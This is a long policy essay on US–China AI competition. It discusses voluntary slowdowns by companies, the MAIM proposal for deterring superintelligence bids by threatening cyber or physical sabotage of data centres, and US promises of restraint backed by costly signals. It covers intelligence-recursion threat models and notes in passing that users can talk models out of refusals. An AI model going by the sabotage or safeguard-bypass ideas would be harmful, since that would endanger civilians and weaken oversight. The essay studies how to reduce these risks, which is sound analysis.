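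By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily. The companies had therefore started or promised outside evaluation, internal controls, regular meetings and a delayed release, none of which needed anyone else's permission. Amodei asked governments for measures that would bind an unwilling developer or a foreign state, including compulsory evaluators, legal room for competitors to coordinate, speed limits, chip export controls and negotiations with China. The Trump administration had made a small start on those negotiations by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

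So even the most prominent corporate plan for slowing down rests on premise (5), that companies cannot resolve the situation on their own. A company may have commercial reasons to want its competitors regulated, so the plan is not independent evidence for the premise. But Amodei has more to gain than most people from showing that responsible companies can manage AI, and he still left the international part of the plan to governments.

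### What companies can achieve by themselves

Amodei has long believed that a careful company can change how its competitors behave. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt the company's published safety methods, and they may copy its practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Most of the evidence is Amodei's own account, although Altman's promise to follow Anthropic on evaluators is a public example of the same effect.

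AI companies could cooperate more without agreeing to pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, though fear of antitrust action may discourage even these. Such work could prevent accidents that no treaty would have stopped, and it would lower k, the shared harm that each racing country causes in the first game-theory table.

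A slowdown by companies could also ease the tension directly. If all the leading American developers slowed down, China would face a smaller American lead and would not have to trust a promise about how the United States would use a larger one. This seems to be the best argument against premise (5). But every important developer would have to join in, and China would have to be able to see that they had. The companies would also have to accept a smaller lead, which Amodei's plan is meant to avoid.

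The race to the top could make China more worried. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that a company can also influence the others from second place, so Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth speeding up the field.

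### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks it would be a mistake to let the industry design its own regulation. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic could revise them when they got in its way. The company was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. (OpenAI did postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.)

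Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no such backing. Karpf thinks that evaluators paid a fifth of what the employees beside them earned would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the industry's funders paid them competitive salaries, they would not be independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

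This is a serious problem, but outside evaluators can still find things companies don't want to hear. Amodei's own case for slowing down relies partly on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A legal duty to admit evaluators, with penalties for obstructing them, would answer much of Karpf's objection, and Amodei's November principles include such a duty. Anthropic would benefit from a law requiring its competitors to do what it already does, but the law might still be worth having.

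The case for an antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". Felstead wants to make cooperation on safety easier, but also opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

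Karpf's criticisms would apply even if the United States had no foreign rival. They are reasons not to leave American safety rules to the industry, whereas premise (5) is about whether companies could calm another state's fears if they tried.

### When governments will not act

A government may have the necessary powers but lack the will or competence to use them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. A legislature could spend that long on one bill, and its members would still know less about the technology than the companies they were regulating.

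Trump's resistance to new safety rules is a bigger obstacle in Washington at the moment than speed. On the day of the Accord, he vowed not to "stifle" AI. A government that wants to win the race may use its powers to speed developers up, in which case voluntary restraint by companies could be the only restraint.

AI companies' efforts could also help a later government that wanted an agreement. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to checking any commitment to slow down, and companies can start learning now what those evaluators need to see. But China would be unlikely to trust evaluators whom an American company had chosen and could dismiss. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on the inspectors for a treaty and guarantee them access.

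## Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects

Negotiating a treaty with inspectors could take years, and either government could refuse to start. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a possible way to defuse the tension that needs no agreement at first. Each great power warns the others that it will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. If they all believe these warnings, none of them makes the attempt.

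*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, makes both a prediction and a recommendation, and Oscar Delaney of IAPS thinks some critics have confused the two. The paper predicts that states will attack a rival's AI projects rather than let that rival develop superintelligence alone, even if no government ever adopts MAIM as a policy. It recommends that governments make this standoff more stable, so that the great powers develop AI slowly and at about the same pace.

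### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully, and it would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI. Russia therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the Americans to keep control.

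Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion, and humans would supervise very little of the research.

A worried state would begin with espionage, which intelligence agencies carry out anyway. If that wasn't enough, it could move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Escalating gradually would give the other side time to recognise a warning and negotiate.

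*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways to make the standoff less accident-prone. Governments would discuss in advance which kinds of AI development they could not accept and how they might respond. They would avoid shielding their own projects so heavily that a rival suspected a bid for dominance. They would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Eventually, they would let each other check how those centres were used.

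MAIM resembles the penalty that gets two countries out of a prisoner's dilemma, except that the rival imposes it directly. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to a treaty. A government is unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if it cannot detect and stop cheating, but under MAIM it would already have some ability to do both.

The threat also has to make a bid for dominance look worse than holding back. Suppose a state values dominance at 10 and a slower future shared with its rivals at 5. If its bid is sabotaged with probability s, and a sabotaged bid is worth f, then bidding has an expected value of 10(1 − s) + fs. Holding back is better when s is above 5/(10 − f).

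| Value of a sabotaged bid (f) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter the bid |
|---|---|
| 5 | No chance short of certainty is enough |
| 3 | More than 71% |
| 0 | More than 50% |
| −10 | More than 25% |

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised an objection that corresponds to the top row. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it might as well risk the attack.

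Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can give up the recursion and keep developing AI by safer methods. A state that insists on the recursion must spend heavily to protect it and put up with steadily worsening attacks. This is a good answer if the slower, safer path is available. If China expected the United States to sabotage any Chinese project that came close to the frontier, it would have nothing to gain by choosing a safer one.

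The lower rows show why a government might threaten something worse than a cyberattack. A harsher threat can deter even if the target thinks it fairly unlikely, but carrying it out is also more likely to start a war. MAIM therefore needs four conditions to hold together:

- Each state can see roughly what its rivals' AI projects are doing.
- Each state knows what kinds of development would provoke an attack.
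- Sabotage sets a project back long enough to matter.
- The state that suffers the sabotage keeps its retaliation limited.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Arnold points out that it relies mostly on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less infrastructure than American developers needed for comparable work. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

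An agency might also have to follow a dozen or more developers, some working at several sites. Arnold expects China to find this easier than the United States will, because security at Western laboratories is poor and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. The two countries would then have unequal knowledge of each other's projects. A single national project might be easier to find than many companies, but a rival could see its creation as the start of a bid for dominance.

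American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was building superintelligence, or they might miss a real breakthrough. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that China is secretly making a bid for superintelligence, and that American intelligence would detect 90% of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to about 83%, so MAIM needs some form of verification before anyone could safely act on it.

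Spying can make the problem worse. The access that lets a government check a rival's progress may also let it steal the rival's methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the government intended. In the dispute over distillation, such suspicions quickly became diplomatic accusations. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to become more open. They are right if the alternative is an unmanaged race. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks based on this uncertain information. If a rival protected its project and refused talks after repeated warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of hostile intent. The rival might only be trying to keep out thieves,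 or might have refused talks because it saw the warnings as aggression.

### Knowing where the line is

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. IAPS describes how a country might exploit this by slowly adding chips and enlarging its training runs, so that no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line. They propose drawing the line at recursion instead, when a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI by themselves.

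Developments in 2026 suggest that this line may be hard to see as well. The AI-assisted research that Amodei warned about in September still counts as assistance under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, but the human share of the work can keep shrinking with no obvious point at which it reaches zero. China may have made private threats, but its public reply to Amodei did not treat American progress towards a recursion as grounds for an attack.

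Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could similarly keep their AI red lines somewhat vague and clarify them through talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed.

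The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, and the American government could decide afterwards how to respond. But a recursion would happen inside a company's computers, and a rival would have to act before seeing the harm it feared.

A state threatening sabotage might also have to act quickly. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years according to most projections, and that governments could choose an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster. An earlier line would leave more time but also forbid more ordinary research, so developers and their governments would have more reason to resist it.

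### Whether sabotage would set a project back

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the RAND commentary's objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it, and the threat would then fail in the case it was meant for.

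Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier AI development is currently easy to sabotage. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Developers also depend on fragile supply chains and have weak security. They could fix some of these problems, but doing so would take time and money away from AI development and slow a bid for dominance.

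The two sides partly describe different aims. Destroying a country's ability to do AI research would take a very large campaign, while interrupting one training run might take a single successful intrusion. But an interruption only delays the target. Delaney, in an analysis for IAPS, counts sabotage as successful if the delay is at least six months. A delay that long could remove most of the average American lead of seven months. If the United States then rebuilt with better protection, China would have to strike again, and the second attempt would be harder.

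Sabotage could also work by making a country distrust its own AI. If China had tampered with an American model, or falsely claimed to have done so, the Pentagon might hesitate to use the model for anything important. China could gain from this without a physical attack, although the United States might respond by training a replacement faster and in greater secrecy.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres

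In March 2026 Iran showed that an armed force could knock commercial data centres offline. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

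Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its service in Bahrain was disrupted again after drone attacks later that month. Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported on 24 March that the company was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world.

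The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about physical vulnerability. Even a country much weaker than the United States could disable large American-owned facilities with drones. But the attacks are much weaker evidence that sabotage can halt a frontier AI project. If another region has spare servers, a bank can move its data there, and an AI developer can do the same with more difficulty. To stop a large training run permanently, an attacker would need to prevent the developer from getting enough suitable chips anywhere.

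Iran also had a different purpose, which was to attack an enemy's supporting infrastructure during a war rather than to prevent a future AI monopoly. According to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026), Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported the American armed forces. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. The military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

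The damage also reached civilians, who lost access to banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Building data centres far from cities would protect city residents, but would not prevent such disruption if the same buildings ran both AI projects and ordinary services. MAIM would be safer if developers kept their largest training runs in separate facilities, though this would also make the targets easier to identify.

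The strikes came after the war had started, so they don't show whether an attack on data centres would start one. Iran also hit sites in the Gulf, whereas China would have to reach the American mainland to stop most frontier projects.

### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Hendrycks and Khoja hope states will stay on the lower steps, where attacks do less damage and are easier to deny. They also say MAIM can work even if the target doesn't know who attacked it, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to start a dangerous project.

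Anonymity would probably reduce the risk of retaliation, but it conflicts with the purpose of mild sabotage, which is to warn a rival that it is nearing a red line. An American company whose training run failed might blame its own engineers or ordinary criminals and keep going. If Beijing privately admitted responsibility, Washington would understand the warning but would also know whom to punish.

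Physical attacks would be far more dangerous. IAPS notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could be sure carried conventional warheads. American commanders might mistake missiles heading for data centres for a nuclear attack. Even if China meant to damage only one AI project, the United States might also retaliate heavily because its economy and armed forces depend on the same computing infrastructure.

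Arnold fears that the threat of sabotage could itself lead to pre-emptive attacks, because each government could conclude that waiting is too risky. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence creates this danger even without such threats, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. Their argument would be stronger if rivals had already agreed on the steps. Without an agreement, one side may see a cyberattack as a warning while the other sees it as the start of a war.

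Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a bid for superintelligent dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view as officials learn more about the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a government that struck before then would have to justify bombing a foreign company for research that most people still regarded as legal.

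### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both ideas rely on rivals staying vulnerable to each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so neither would be safe from the other's retaliation. Under MAIM, states would similarly leave their AI projects partly exposed to sabotage.

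Under MAD, a state threatens to punish its enemy after an attack, and it can wait because enough of its weapons will survive. A state relying on MAIM instead threatens to attack a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, and it may lose its chance if it waits too long. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

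Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the comparison with MAD mainly as a teaching aid. They argue that MAD has worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years while states move to a system they can verify. They think MAIM more closely resembles American attempts to use force to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The comparison with Iran does little to support their case. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but China and Russia have them. Five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, the attempt to contain Iran had given way to a much larger war. The war may have had several causes, but it is hard to cite the case as evidence that a state can use force against a rival's programme and keep the conflict small.

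### American planning to stop a Chinese AGI

MAIM's prediction also depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously enough to consider attacking over it. Delaney and Wildeford doubted this in an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare operations against a rival's most important technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had asked readers of their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, to imagine how the United States would respond if China took the lead and came close to AI that could improve itself.

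Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Barack Obama, examined a similar situation in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He asked what the United States and China might do if AGI existed or was imminent, without trying to predict whether it would arrive. Among other things, he recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI.

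The options included military force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article in French, reports that Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

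Stokes's report gives some support to MAIM's prediction, because in it a mainstream defence analyst works through the choices that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected governments to face. It does not show that the American government has adopted the idea. Stokes also wrote that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that China had not made AGI its overriding goal. If American officials agreed, they would have less reason to order an attack. Stokes recommended keeping AGI on the agenda for talks like those in Beijing, where President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed AI three months before CNAS published the report.

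A secret exercise would not deter China unless the United States told Chinese officials about it or let them find out. Publicly discussing bombing could deter China, but it could also convince Chinese officials that they need to hide their data centres or prepare to strike American ones.

### The chance that MAIM works, and who would have to make it work

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. In Delaney's estimate, there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence.

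On the same numbers, there is about a 17% chance that China does that much damage and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which the threat leads to restraint, it would leave both countries in a serious confrontation in two others. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM could be a fairly accurate prediction and still be a dangerous policy.

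Whether to encourage this kind of deterrence depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be compared with losing control of superintelligence. Someone who thinks developers need many more years to make superintelligence safe might accept some risk of escalation to get them, while someone who thinks developers could manage without the delay probably would not. Delaney adds that people may disagree about how good a future shared between the United States and China would be.

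Governments would have to choose, because the two views call for opposite preparations. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should leave data centres remote and stop short of the tightest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor them and could sabotage them without bombing. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them, as part of a strategy that also includes promises of restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the American AI industry more resilient. If a country expects its AI to survive an attack, it has less reason to panic and its rival has less reason to attack.

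In the United States, private developers make many of these security decisions. Protecting models from theft also makes them harder for China to monitor or disrupt, so ordinary security could weaken MAIM. Few companies would willingly leave their most valuable property exposed to a foreign intelligence service, and they could not promise that Washington would tolerate the intrusion. The American government could make that promise and set common security rules for several developers without taking over their research.

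## Promising not to use an AI advantage against other states

MAIM is meant to stop any state from getting far ahead in AI. Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it got far ahead anyway, or if China thought the United States was about to. They propose a strategy called restraint, in which the United States tries to show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if its AI would let it easily "trample" them. It could still build the AI, grow rich from it and compete with China in other ways.

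*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" in its usual foreign-policy sense, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. A government could follow that policy and still plan to use AI to overpower China.

Patell and Guest claim only that restraint is plausible enough to compare with other ways to prevent a war, not that it is the best one. The main difficulty with restraint is the commitment problem: a promise by a country that is about to become much stronger is hard to believe.

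### Why an aggressive state would make the same promise

Suppose the United States promises to leave China alone, and breaking the promise would damage its reputation by 5 units. If the United States is restrained, it sees no gain in dominating China, so it makes the promise and keeps it. If it is aggressive, it values dominance at 100 units. It makes the same promise to avoid a preventive attack, then breaks it for a net gain of 95. China therefore can't tell from the promise whether the United States is restrained or aggressive.

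A penalty of 100 or more would solve this, because even an aggressive United States would gain nothing by breaking its promise. China still wouldn't know whether the United States was aggressive, but it would no longer need to. In Patell and Guest's model, promises mostly work by changing states' incentives rather than by revealing their intentions. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will copy almost any signal that prevents one. The exception is an aggressive state that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. If the penalty were large enough, that state would refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive.

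The same difficulty appears in great-power politics without AI. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it wants later. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but American observers couldn't tell whether it was content or biding its time. The United States hedged by competing harder but did not go to war. With AI, the United States might be the rising state, and China would have to guess its intentions.

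Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that a decisive AI advantage would make worse. The first, the power shift problem, is that penalties that would restrain the United States today would matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second is that its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would behave then, because other countries can still punish it for behaving badly.

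The type shift problem is that a sincere promise may not last. A new president might want different things, or the same officials might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach. Suppose China would lose 30 units from a preventive war and 100 if the United States trampled its interests. China should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a restrained United States will turn aggressive and break its promise.

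### Four ways to make a promise costly

In political science, a costly signal is an action that backs up a promise or threat at some loss to the sender. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the sender takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later. For each kind of signal, the table shows an aggressive state's payoff from dominating its rival and from holding back, assuming it values dominance at 100.

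| Kind of cost | When the state pays | AI example | Cost of 5: dominate / hold back | Cost of 120: dominate / hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge never to use AI against another state's sovereignty | 95 / 0 | −20 / 0 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does | Building large facilities to test AI systems | 95 / −5 | −20 / −120 |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the chips in its data centres year after year | 95 / −5 | −20 / −120 |
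| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps the promise | Leaving AI chips in another country's custody as a deposit | 95 / 0 | −20 / 0 |

A cost of 5 never stops the aggressive state, which gains 100 by choosing dominance over holding back. A cost of 120 stops it only if the state can avoid or recover the cost by behaving well. Sunk and instalment costs of any size leave that gain at 100, because the state pays them in both cases. They may still support a promise indirectly, for example if voters dislike seeing a leader waste money on a commitment and then abandon it.

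The examples of test facilities and chip accounting come from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also suggests investing in AI whose workings people can interpret more easily, as an example of a reducible cost. That might show a commitment to safety, but an aggressive state would benefit from interpretable AI too. A deposit that the state loses if it attacks is a better signal of restraint.

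Tying hands works only if somebody punishes a broken promise. Yoder doubts that voters would, because the public often wants its leaders to be tough on adversaries. In some experiments, voters punished a broken assurance less than a broken threat, or not at all. But Takei found in another survey experiment, cited by Patell and Guest, that the cost to a country's reputation can make its assurances credible. Allies might also object, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. There is probably some penalty for breaking a promise, but it could easily be too small to make the promise credible.

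Even a well-meaning state may hesitate to send a strong signal. If the United States gave up a weapon to reassure China, it would also have less protection against Russia. Yoder points out that honest states then send only weak signals, which dishonest states can copy while giving up little.

In 2017, Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory. Each kind made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This is mildly encouraging for the idea of a deposit. But the participants were judging a threat, and reducible costs normally support threats by reducing what a state would lose by fighting. Kennedy did this during the Cuban missile crisis, for example, when he evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo Bay. A promise of restraint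 has to do the opposite and increase what the state would lose by attacking.

### Removing the option of attack

The United States could try to make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for a decisive attack, such as the ability to design a "wonder weapon", or AI that has those abilities but always refuses to use them for that purpose, even if the government orders it to. If China were certain the guarantee would hold, it would not have to worry about American intentions.

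Nobody knows how to provide that certainty. AI tends to acquire dangerous abilities as it becomes more capable, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users can often get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo that training. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no second, secret system without the guarantee.

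Even a guarantee that an AI system obeyed perfectly might cover too little. A system that refused to design weapons could still invent a sensor or material that human engineers put into weapons. Preventing this would mean blocking a lot of useful science. The system might also help to build a successor that did not refuse, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee to the next. Patell and Guest warn that passing it on could itself be dangerous, because developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and somebody could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

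*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests enforcing such limits through the chips that run AI, but Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

### What the United States could start doing now

Patell and Guest also list less ambitious measures. Each is weak alone, but they hope that several together might be convincing.

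Diplomacy is the easiest option to begin. Private assurances are easy to give insincerely, so they prove little, but regular talks would help American officials learn, while there was still time to do more, whether China believed them. The talks would also give Chinese officials a better chance of noticing if American aims changed. The two governments could discuss uses of AI that benefit both, such as eradicating diseases.

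Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could restrict access to any version of a model that lacks this principle, audit its use, and change the specification through a public process. These measures would make a change of policy slower and more visible, but a trained model does not always follow its specification.

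The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The Pentagon could also loosen the secrecy around its most sensitive weapons, which it protects through Special Access Programs. It may disclose some of these programs to only a few members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest no longer allowing this limited disclosure for weapons derived from AI. New rules for such weapons might, however, convince China that the United States was about to have some.

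Congress could make a surprise attack harder to launch by passing a law that requires the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval, including in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Depending on its wording, a consultation law might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. A president might also carry out the strike as a covert operation, and the law lets presidents limit notice of those to a small group of congressional leaders.

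The model specifications are the only one of these measures that private developers could start by themselves. Several companies could adopt the same wording, so restraint does not require a single national project. But the companies could not stop the government from commissioning a different model, and the remaining measures need the president, the Pentagon or Congress. Legislation probably offers the best protection against the type shift problem, since a new president can replace officials and rewrite internal rules much faster than Congress can repeal a law.

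### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three further ideas as speculative. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it attacked. They think AI chips might work well for this. The chips would be in a country over which the United States had little control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them after an attack.

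The size of the deposit is hard to set, because an amount that looks enormous now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing prized historical artefacts, since AI could not make more of them. The United States might also try to take its property back by force, though it would have to strike its adversary and the holder at the same time.

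Active shields, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Its computer would only need to determine the missile's location, which is much easier than working out who started a war. But the shields would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and the United States could not secretly remove the limits. Both countries would have reasons to fool the sensors, the United States to unlock its weapons and China to keep them locked.

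With automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger a penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres, without anyone having to order it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a diplomatic equivalent. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would do more harm with automatic degradation, because an adversary that faked evidence of an American strike could switch off American systems just before launching its own strike.

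All three ideas would need government action, because no company can make commitments about the country's weapons or give another state power over them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and say it is far from obvious that the country should.

### Mazarr's case for mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI projects. Patell and Guest want to restrain the country that gets ahead, but this pledge would mainly restrain the one that fears falling behind. That country would give up the threat of attack that MAIM relies on.

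Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on pledges alone. The United States would also need good intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the strategy is resilience, which includes protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing the public for emergencies. A country that can survive an attack and retaliate doesn't need to trust its rival as much. Like Frelinger and Mueller's plan, the strategy is meant to reduce the danger whether or not the United States wins the race.

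Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. New discoveries would often take years to become useful products or weapons. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the other. The greater danger would be a series of separate harms, such as terrorists making a new pathogen, which both governments would want to prevent. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model.

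Evidence about armies and factories fits this forecast fairly well, but evidence about AI research fits it less well. Seven months after Mazarr's essay, Amodei warned that AI was speeding up its own development. Mazarr concedes that both governments might think differently if they saw a clear threshold ahead.

Two parts of the strategy also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions but to hide and disperse some of its AI facilities. The hidden facilities would be harder to attack, but China might take them as evidence of a secret bid for dominance.

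### Whether partial reassurance would be enough

Some Americans will object that the United States should not make any concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer badly in a war with China even if it won, and that the country would give up only the ability to trample its rivals. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep deterrence stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Patell and Guest worry, though, that once the United States could make binding promises about AI, adversaries might demand more than respect for their sovereignty.

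American leaders are sending nearly the opposite signal. Rendall and colleagues cite Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins, and CSIS quotes the claim in the administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". Chinese officials who read such statements have reason to doubt a promise that the winner would leave them alone.

A more fundamental objection is that the promise could not convince China, whatever the United States said. Yoder's work supports this objection, arguing that reassuring a rival is possible but systematically harder than showing a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest largely agree about the worst case, in which China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. But they argue that China is probably much less certain, so the United States may need to reassure it only a little.

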